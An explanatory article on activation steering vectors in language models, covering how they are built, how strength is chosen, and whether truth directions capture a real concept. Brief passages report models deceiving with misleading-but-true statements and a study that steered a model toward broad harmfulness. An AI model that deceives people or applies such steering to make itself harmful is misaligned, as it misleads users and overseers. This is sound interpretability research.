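# Can a steering vector capture a complex concept? Truthfulness, functions and types in language models

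## What a steering vector is and how one is made

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model runs, to change what it writes. The prompt and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. Researchers have made steering vectors for positive sentiment, the topic of weddings and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They have also tried to make them for truth, the instruction "give the opposite of this word" and the type of a variable in a computer program, which are harder to picture as a single quantity. It is an open question whether one vector can represent something so abstract or only makes certain words and formats more likely, and the answer depends partly on how the researcher obtained the numbers.

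### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. In "the capital of France is", for example, a head can move information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word. The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately.

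Each part computes an output and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than overwriting that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A token's activation at a given layer is the vector in its residual stream at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token.

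This additive design makes steering easy. Every layer already adds a vector to the stream, so a researcher can add one more, and the later layers process it along with everything else. According to Elhage and colleagues, information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

The commonest recipe has three steps, and Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give a clean version of it. They start with pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; answer A accepts, answer B refuses. One prompt of the pair is the question followed by "A", the other is the same question followed by "B". They then run both prompts through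 the model and record the activation at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. Finally they subtract the second activation from the first and average over all the pairs. With μ₊ for the average activation on prompts that show the behaviour and μ₋ for the average on those that do not, the result is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

which is why the method goes by the name of difference in means.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, and averaging shrinks differences that vary randomly from pair to pair. The resulting vector keeps the property along with anything else that consistently accompanies it. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations on their prompts always separate by answer letter, whatever the behaviour. If the accepting answer were always "A", the vector would therefore include a large component for that letter. With a single pair, there is no averaging to reduce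 incidental differences. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a vector by subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love", and these two words differ in more than sentiment.

Researchers cannot yet work out from theory which layer to use, so they try them all. Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects at layer 13 and adjacent layers in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Activations for prompts that showed a behaviour began to separate from activations for those that did not about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal, the separation appeared quite suddenly at layer 10 of the smaller model.

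### Adding the vector, and how much of it

To steer, the researcher replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a number chosen by hand. (Other papers write c or λ for it, or call it a coefficient or multiplier.) A negative α pushes away from the property.

Suppose that each activation had only two numbers. The examples with the property average (3, 1) and those without it average (1, 2), so v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). A new prompt produces the activation (0, 2). With α = 0.5, the steered activation is (0, 2) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1, 1.5). This is closer to the average with the property than (0, 2) was, but still closer to the average without it. With α = 10, the steered activation would be (20, −8), far from anything that either set of examples produced, and the later layers would receive an input unlike any in training.

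It also matters where the vector is added, so two papers can use the same formula and still do rather different things to the model. The vector need not be added at the position it was extracted from, and *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the extraction and injection positions. Panickssery and colleagues extract the vector at the answer letter but inject it at every position after the user's prompt. Turner and colleagues inject it at the start of the prompt. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) adds it at the last token of the input, in all layers at once.

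With suitable settings, a steering vector can have a clear effect. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, adding the hallucination vector of Panickssery and colleagues with α = 1 raised the average probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. Adding their sycophancy vector had little effect, with the average probability of the sycophantic answer going from 0.63 to 0.60.

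Steering has no visible effect when α is too small, and the text becomes incoherent when α is too large. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) applied a vector for negative sentiment to the sentence "the taste is excellent!" At strengths 0.5 and 1 the sentence came back unchanged. At 1.5 the model began to repeat that the taste was bitter, and at 2 it produced the fluent "the taste is unpleasant." Larger models have the same problem. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to make Qwen3.5-27B broadly harmful. At α = 1 all 313 answers were coherent, but only one met the criterion for misalignment. At α = 3 only 63 were still coherent, and at α = 5 only 4. Across the many behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score under steering was 49.3, compared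 with about 88 when the experimenters asked for the behaviour in the prompt.

These values of α can't be compared across papers, because the effect of a given α also depends on the length of v and on how many layers and positions receive the vector. Doubling v and halving α leaves the intervention unchanged. In the personality study, text turned to gibberish once α went above 0.4 or below −0.4, while Turner and colleagues usually searched values between 3 and 20.

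*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) explains the pattern mathematically. In its simplified model, as α grows, most words that belong to the target concept become more probable up to a peak and then decline, while the few words most strongly associated with the concept keep rising until they take nearly all the probability. Words outside the concept reach their peak earlier. Between these points is a useful range in which the target words are ahead and probability is still spread among them. The peak also moves from one context to another, which suggests that no single α suits every prompt. The researchers checked their predictions on eleven language models. But the theory treats a concept as a fixed set of vocabulary items, which they admit is unrealistic for abstract concepts, so it best explains steering toward concepts that a list of words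 can define, the least disputed kind.

### Other ways to find a direction

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. If it is linear, its weights also form a vector. This vector generally differs from the difference in means, because a probe is trained to separate the two classes as reliably as possible, not to find the path between their centres. Suppose that in the example above, within each class, the second number varies from prompt to prompt independently of the first and with four times its variance. A standard linear classifier (Fisher's discriminant) then divides each component of the difference in means by that component's variance, which gives the direction (2, −0.25). This direction gives little weight to the noisy second number, which is sensible for prediction, but adding it to an activation does not move the activation along the line from one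 centre to the other.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, find their direction by principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which data vary most. They put each stimulus into a template asking how much of the concept it contains, and record the activation at the last token. They then pair up the activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, and compute the first principal component of the differences, which they call the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 stimuli are typically enough. The pairs need no labels. Without labels, some differences might come out near (2, −1) and others near (−2, 1), for example. Their mean is close to zero, but they lie along the same axis, so the method still recovers it. Labels are needed only afterwards, to determine which end of the axis is which and which layer to use. However, the first component follows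 the largest difference between the stimuli, even if that is their length or tone.

Zou and colleagues detect the concept in a new text by taking the dot product of the text's activation with the reading vector. They control the model in three ways. The first uses the reading vector, which pushes every input in the same direction. The second uses a contrast vector, which is the difference between the model's activations on the same input under two opposed prompts. It has to be computed again for each input, but they found it considerably stronger than the reading vector. The third, LoRRA, trains small additional weight matrices to produce the shift. Because this changes the network, LoRRA is not a steering vector in the sense used so far.

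Zou and colleagues also use operations other than plain addition. One adds v if the activation already points towards it and subtracts v if the activation points away, which strengthens the activation's existing tendency. In the two-number example, it turns (0, 2) into (−2, 3). Another removes the part of the activation that lies along v, and gives (0.8, 1.6). Removal tests whether the model needs the direction, while addition tests whether the direction can change the model's behaviour. Zou and colleagues reported large gains in honesty with tools of this kind.

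All of these directions are extracted from activations that the model produced on its own. A steering vector can also be trained by optimisation. Subramani and colleagues froze GPT-2, started from a random vector, and used gradient descent to adjust it until the model, with the vector added, gave the highest possible probability to a target sentence. (They call this "extracting" in their title, but the procedure is training.) The resulting vectors made the model reproduce sentences almost word for word. If an extracted vector changes behaviour, then something the model computes when it processes the concept is enough to cause that change. A successful trained vector shows only that some vector can produce the behaviour, and gradient descent may have found one that is far from any activation the model produces in ordinary use.

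Trained steering vectors came first. In *Harnessing the Latent Space*, Subramani (2026) recounts that he and his co-workers steered LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, in 2019 and coined the term "steering vector" in their 2022 work on GPT-2. At that time, the term covered only vectors that made the model generate one particular sequence exactly. However, the 2022 paper also averaged the trained vectors for positive and for negative restaurant reviews and subtracted one average from the other, which was already a way of steering towards a concept. In 2023, Turner and colleagues skipped the training and subtracted activations directly. Zou and colleagues followed that year, introducing the name "representation engineering" and targeting many more concepts, including honesty, emotion and power-seeking.

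### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector to many different activations makes sense only if the direction means roughly the same thing in all of them. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its best-known form holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong version covers all features, while the weak version covers only some. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole field of representation engineering as depending on this hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims about concepts that come in matched pairs, such as king and queen: that the differences within all pairs lie in a common subspace, that a linear probe can measure the concept,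 and that adding a steering vector can change it.

Turner and colleagues argue that steering is better evidence than probing of what information a model uses. A probe that predicts sentiment from activations shows that the information is present, but the model might never use it. If adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector makes the model write affectionately, the later layers must be responding to that direction. The argument seems sound, and they limit it to the contexts they examined, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Adding their wedding vector at the best layer made over 90% of completions mention weddings, compared with about 2% without it. However, they measured this by counting wedding-related words, so a vector that only promoted those words would have scored just as well.

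The strong version is probably false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Almost no result could refute the weak version. They conclude that a claim of linearity has definite content only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy at one layer. The network did have a linear representation, but of a different feature from the one researchers first looked for. Likewise, when a steering vector fails, the model may still have a linear representation of a different concept from the one the researcher picked.

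### Two meanings of "function type"

The phrase "function type" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, a function is an operation the model carries out on its input, and its type is the kind of operation, such as giving the antonym, translating into French or naming the capital. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) describes a way to make a vector for such a function. The researcher writes many prompts that demonstrate the function, such as "hot:cold, old:", and averages the model's activations at the last token across them. The researcher then adds this average to the model's activations when the prompt contains a new word and no demonstrations. This basic version does not subtract activations from a contrasting set of prompts.

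The second sense of "type" comes from programming. In typed code, a programmer can declare that a variable or function argument holds a particular kind of value, such as text (str) or a decimal number (float), and a language model can fill in these annotations where they are missing. The two senses group functions differently. An antonym function and a capital-city function are different types of task, but written as code both take a string and return a string, so they would have the same type annotations.

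## What "surface-level" means and how to test for it

A steering vector is surface-level if its effect depends on particular words, formats or styles and disappears when these change, even though the concept stays the same. For example, a vector for positive sentiment would be surface-level if it made a model write favourable restaurant reviews in English but not in German.

Two sets of test inputs, T and T′, make the definition exact. Both call for the same concept, but they differ in wording, format or language. Let E(v, T) be the average change that the vector v produces on T, in some measure of the concept, minus the average change that random vectors of the same length produce. The fraction of the effect that survives is

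E(v, T′) / E(v, T)

and v is surface-level, with respect to that kind of change, if the fraction is close to zero. Suppose that the sentiment vector raises the proportion of favourable reviews by 40 percentage points in English and by 22 in German, while random vectors raise it by 4 in both. An effect of 36 points has become one of 18, so half of it survives. The fraction means little if the effect on T was tiny to begin with, or if the unsteered model already scores so high on T′ that no vector could add much.

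The case that steering vectors need not be surface-level rests on three premises about some particular vector:

1. The vector changes behaviour in line with the concept on inputs that played no part in making it.
2. The words that the vector promotes directly do not account for the change.
3. The effect survives a change of wording, format or language.

Therefore, the vector captures the concept.

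One vector that meets all three conditions would be enough to show that a steering vector can capture a complex concept, even if many others fail. But the premises don't strictly entail this conclusion. They rule out only the less interesting explanations of a vector's success that researchers have thought of, so the conclusion could be wrong if researchers missed one.

### Testing on new inputs

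The basic test is to make the vector from one set of inputs and measure its effect on another. The vector passes if it clearly beats equally disruptive random vectors on the new inputs. The random vectors are a necessary control because adding any large enough vector changes what a model writes, and some of the changes will look like success.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report an experiment in which a steering vector passed one test and failed another. They asked three Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, 4,000 factual questions and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Their "unknown" vector was the difference in means between questions that a model never got right in six attempts and questions that it got right at least once. They computed a vector from each half of the questions and used it to steer the model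 on the other half. On questions where a model's wrong answers had varied between attempts, steering towards "unknown" raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random vector. On questions that the model had got right in another attempt, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of errors, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random vector, so there is no good evidence that the "unknown" vector helps a model recall facts.

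Even a clear pass doesn't show which concept the vector represents. In this experiment, the models had declined to answer 82%, 92% and 68% of the questions in the "never right" group, so the vector may have more to do with declining than with not knowing. Testing on new questions from the same dataset can't show which, because declining and not knowing occur together there too.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* why truth is especially exposed to this objection. Researchers need to test statements that are clearly true or false, and among these, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online, that scientists accept and that most Westerners believe. Researchers can separate truth from one of these properties by testing inputs that have one without the other, such as falsehoods that most people believe. Each such test addresses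 only one alternative to truth, and only an alternative that somebody has thought of.

### Testing for promoted words

A vector that passes on new inputs may still do nothing more than raise the scores of certain words. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can separate this direct effect from the rest. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation h by a matrix U, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a researcher adds αv at an earlier layer, the final activation becomes h + αv + d, where d is the change that v causes in the outputs of later layers. Leaving aside a rescaling step before U, the scores change by

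αUv + Ud

The first term raises the scores of a fixed list of tokens by the same amounts for every prompt. Decoding a vector into vocabulary means computing Uv and looking at the tokens with the highest scores.

A vector fails this test if those tokens are the words the experiment counts and most of the effect remains when the researcher adds the vector after the last layer, where only the direct term is left. It passes if the effect depends on the later layers. Measuring the effect layer by layer gives similar evidence. The vectors of Panickssery and colleagues worked best well before the end of the network, as one would expect if later layers contributed to the effect. A vector for positive sentiment should make "delicious" more likely, so related words at the top of the list don't by themselves mean that a vector fails. The researcher has to check whether it does anything else.

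The main objection is that the second term, Ud, can also amount to promoting a word. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) used the logit lens to decode activations at every layer while models wrote in other languages. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, its intermediate activations decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns came out. Grammatical words such as "du" did not go through English first. A vector could therefore promote the English word "water" halfway through the network and make the model write "eau". The direct term would not explain the French word, yet the vector would still stand for a single word. An unreadable list doesn't prove much either, since activations from early layers are hard to decode anyway.

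### Testing for transfer

Testing the third premise means changing something that the extraction prompts had in common. If they were all multiple-choice questions in English, the tests should include open questions and other languages. The vector passes if it keeps most of its effect and fails if it does no better than a random vector.

Herrmann and Levinstein set a similar requirement for measurements of what a model believes. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so a method that gives different answers for them is measuring the wording rather than the belief. This requirement is hard to meet in practice. Some probes for truth stop working once the sentences contain "not", and vectors for functions such as "give the antonym" can depend on the format of the examples.

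A failure here is evidence against the vector, but much weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept. The vector may include the format of the extraction prompts as well as the concept, or the researcher may have used the wrong layer, position or strength in the new setting. The model may also represent a slightly different feature from the one the researcher picked, as the Othello network did. If one method fails to find a direction, another might still find it.

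### Why a good probe can steer badly

A search for a steering vector can fail if it takes the vector from a probe, because the direction that best predicts a concept isn't always the best one to add. Suppose one number in the activation is the concept plus noise, and a second number is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first number, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) raises the first number but also lowers the second, which is unrelated to the concept.

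In their main experiment, Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between a probe and the difference in means. The directions have the form

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and λ ≥ 0 controls how far the direction ignores Σ. The earlier two-number example, with a difference in means of (2, −1) and variances of 1 and 4, shows how this works. At λ = 0 the direction is that of Fisher's discriminant, (2, −0.25). At λ = 2.5, the average of the two variances, it is about (2, −0.54), and at a hundred times that value it is (2, −0.99), almost exactly the difference in means.

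They tested 13 values of λ, plus the difference in means itself, in the same three models. For truthfulness, they used true and false answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and measured how much steering widened the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the log-odds of positive against negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was". Because a direction can appear to steer well merely by disturbing the model more, they compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

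Prediction worked best when λ was near the average variance, where a text with the property scored higher than a text without it 96–98% of the time. With the difference in means, the figure was 60–89%. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large, which gives a direction much nearer the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. A sweep over ten depths in each model gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

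Exactly which direction steers best is less certain. For sentiment, when the probe and the steering prompts used the same texts, the direction at the average variance steered only 22–54% as strongly as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction had no advantage in two of the three models. In an earlier comparison, the best probe had seemed to steer about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better. But that probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts used only the first 24 words plus the closing phrase.

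In Gemma, testing only the difference in means could have led someone to conclude wrongly that the truthfulness direction depended on an instruction in the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker removed that instruction and put a line break between question and answer, the effect of the difference in means fell from 0.56 to 0.19. But an intermediate direction still reached 0.39 on one of the two held-out sets, and the direction at the average variance beat the difference in means by 30%.

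These results cover three concepts, including "unknown", and all the truthfulness data come from one benchmark. Steering is measured as a gap in likelihood, which can widen without changing the model's answer. Still, prediction and steering differ consistently enough that high probe accuracy should not count as evidence for the first premise, nor a probe's failure to steer as strong evidence that the model has no usable direction.

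### When an activation represents something

The difference between predicting and steering also affects what "captures" means in the conclusion. Under the weakest standard in *Use and usability* (2026), an internal state represents anything it carries information about, even if that information doesn't affect behaviour. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Almost any activation would represent almost any property of the prompt, and an accurate probe would be enough to show that a vector captures a concept.

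Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for whether a model's activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information to perform its task, and they can, at least in principle, misrepresent it. For example, if a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a possible explanation is that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if activations can be wrong. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

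Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about it less general. Herrmann and Levinstein find the criterion redundant for truth, because anything that can mark a sentence as true can mark the wrong sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criterion to a network that almost perfectly implements a circuit for checking whether two things are the same. When such a network gives the wrong label, a natural explanation is that it misrepresented two different inputs as the same.

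The criterion seems worth keeping for steering vectors because it suggests a test that involves no steering. When the unsteered model treats a false statement as true, the activation should lie on the "true" side if the direction stands for truth as the model uses it, and on the "false" side if the direction only tracks the researcher's labels.

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief-like representation are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a model can satisfy each to varying degrees. Coherence covers rewording and logical combinations such as "A and B". Uniformity requires the same direction to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Harding's list has no equivalent of coherence or uniformity, though both matter for the third premise.

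Their account of use also suggests a better test of the second premise than decoding. In one of their hypotheticals, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper. A vector that only promoted the word "false" would not change the recommendation in this way.

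We can say that a vector captures a concept, in a given model and over a given range of tasks, if it meets three conditions. First, ordinary activations vary along the vector as the concept varies. Second, moving activations along it changes behaviour as a change in the concept would, including consequences that don't name the concept. Third, both of these hold across wordings and subjects. A trained vector can meet the second condition without meeting the first.

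### Languages, sentiment and topic words

"Surface-level" describes how a vector relates to a concept, so a vector can fully capture a concept that is itself superficial. For example, a vector that switches the output from English to French changes only which words appear, but the concept it targets is the French language. If it keeps the output in French equally well when the topic, task and format change, as between recipes and legal contracts, it is not surface-level. Decoding the vector is little help here, because a vector for French should promote French words.

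In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) made language vectors by averaging the difference in activations between parallel texts in English and another language. They added each vector to the model's activations on prompts that contained worked examples in English and a question in the other language. They counted correct answers, so promoting foreign words would not directly explain an improvement. On maths problems in 12 languages, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.0% to 65.9%. Accuracy was 62.4% with random vectors of the same length, 62.1% with the vector for the most distant language, and 63.6% with the vector for the nearest language. Random vectors thus account for more than a quarter of the gain, but the rest seems to depend on the language.

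Transfer was only partial. Vectors and settings from a different maths dataset raised accuracy from 63.5% to 65.9%, while those from the benchmark itself raised it to 67.9%. The gain was 2.4 points instead of 4.4, so by the definition above, a little over half of the effect transferred, before any correction for random vectors. Kirtane and Huang describe this as nearly as much, which is true only of the final scores.

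Sentiment is harder to separate from words, because people express it largely through words such as "great" and "awful". Sadeghi and Becker's measure, the log-odds of positive against negative words, would give a high score to a vector that only promoted "great". A stricter test would be to ask the steered model whether it would go back to a restaurant and whether it would warn a friend against going. A vector for positive sentiment should make "yes" more likely for the first question and "no" more likely for the second. One that only promotes cheerful words would probably make "yes" more likely for both.

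Whether a vector for a topic word counts as surface-level depends on whether the concept is supposed to be the word itself or the subject it names. Schut and colleagues made vectors for 72 target words, including "animal" and "thermodynamics", and used them to steer four models in five languages. English vectors generally worked best, even for output in Dutch, French, German or Mandarin, so the vectors were not tied to one spelling. However, the researchers counted a trial as a success if the sentence was coherent and contained the target word. On this measure, a vector for the word "animal", in any language, would do as well as a vector for the subject of animals. Distinguishing the two would require counting sentences that are about animals, such as ones about lions or zoos, but never use the word.

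## Whether models have a direction for true and false

True sentences can't be identified just by the words they contain. "Paris is in Poland" is false, but many true sentences also end in "Poland", such as "Warsaw is in Poland". If true and false statements separate along one direction in a model's activations, that direction is therefore unlikely to represent particular words. This should make truth a better test case than sentiment, although truth is also easy to confuse with other properties.

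### Four things called truthfulness

A statement is true if it agrees with the facts. A model treats a statement as true if it behaves as though the statement were true, for example by labelling it true or drawing conclusions from it. A model is honest if it asserts only what it treats as true and doesn't try to mislead. A score on a truthfulness benchmark such as TruthfulQA measures how much a model favours the answers that the benchmark's makers marked as true.

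Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", it is honest, although the answer is false and earns no credit on a benchmark. If it answers "Canberra" to mislead the user, it is dishonest, although the answer is true and earns full credit.

Honesty can also vary while truth stays the same. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open-source models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, hold truth fixed when they look for a direction for deception. They take 306 true facts, cut off the last five words of each, and put each fact after an instruction that calls the assistant honest and again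 after one that calls it deceptive. Both versions contain the same truncated fact, so the difference between their activations can't be a difference in truth.

Work on truth directions is about the first two of the four, whether a statement is true and whether the model treats it as true. Researchers can look up only the first, so they tend to label statements according to whether they are true and to choose ones that the model will very probably get right.

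### Probes with and without labels

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, which each have 32 layers, and took activations from five layers between the 16th and the last. They trained the classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one topic.

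Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, which does not supply a single direction to steer with. But a linear probe does about as well on these statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained both kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, and each ranked a random true statement above a random false one at least 96% of the time. (This measure is the AUC, and guessing gives 50%.)

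Labels have a drawback: people write them, so a probe may learn what people believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search:

1. Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two texts is true.
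2. Record the model's activation on each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This removes the difference between the two words themselves.
3. Pick a direction θ and an offset b, and convert each activation φ into a probability σ(θ·φ + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text.
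4. Adjust θ and b to minimise the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one is close to 0, which penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, this method got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The direction also carried over between tasks, averaging 71.8% accuracy after training only on Amazon reviews.

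Burns and colleagues tried to separate what a model treats as true from what it writes by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of their probe rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, most of the other models were not misled. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text itself may have confused UnifiedQA.

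A more basic problem is that nothing in the loss refers to truth. Any property that exactly one text in each pair has will satisfy it. If every question mentioned a professor's opinion, for example, "agrees with the professor" would also satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues more generally that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the interpretation that gave the higher accuracy.

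### The objection from negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and concluded that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They used LLaMA 30b, according to their short account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. In the simplest failure, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which had been trained on affirmative statements, stopped working when Levinstein and Herrmann negated those statements with "not".

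This objection is serious because anyone who treats "Paris is in France" as true should treat "Paris is not in France" as false. A probe that classifies the first correctly but not the second has presumably learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

A probe that seems to detect truth could instead be detecting how probable the text is. In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability is 0.85 for sentences about the locations of cities and 0.95 for translations of Spanish words. For the negated versions it is −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for probable text would therefore appear to detect truth very well in statements without negation, but would get most negated statements wrong.

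### *The Geometry of Truth*

These correlations come from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which tests whether truth probes detect more than the probability of the text. It uses Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The datasets are deliberately simple. Some follow one template on one topic, such as city locations, Spanish translations or comparisons between numbers from 51 to 99. Others add "not", or join two statements with "and" or "or". As a control, Marks and Tegmark made 10,000 snippets of text that aren't statements of fact, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely.

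Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the model stores a statement's truth. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. Three groups of activations pushed the answer towards "TRUE": those at the city's name, those at the end of the prompt, where the activation already decodes to words like "true", and those at the statement's last word and full stop. Information about the whole statement seems to collect in this last group, so they used activations at the full stop, from statements without any "TRUE" or "FALSE" label.

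In the smallest model, comparisons between numbers clustered by the words they contained, such as "eighty". In the middle one, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements. In the largest, both kinds separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts. This fits the pattern, but three models from one family are a small sample.

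The transfer results are the best evidence that the probes detect something general. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly with all three methods of finding the direction, even though number comparisons and translations share almost no content words. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely snippets did well on affirmative translations but worse than chance on some datasets, especially where true statements tend to be improbable. So probability alone can't explain the success of the truth probes.

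Marks and Tegmark then used the directions to steer. They gave the model labelled translations followed by a new one, and added the direction to its activations at the last word and full stop. They scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, adding it once turned an average false statement into an average true one. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over the statements. The size of the effect on false statements is

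(D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises D to 0.56 for the false ones, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that after steering, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In each cell of the table, the first number is the effect of adding the direction to false statements, and the second is the effect of subtracting it from true ones.

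| Source of the direction | Difference in means, 13B | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference in means, 70B | Logistic regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| City locations, with negations | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.67 / 1.01 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 1.03 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
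| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.46 |

A vector made from sentences about cities can make a model label false translations as true and true ones as false. The vector probably doesn't just make the model write "TRUE", since that word didn't appear in the statements used to make it.

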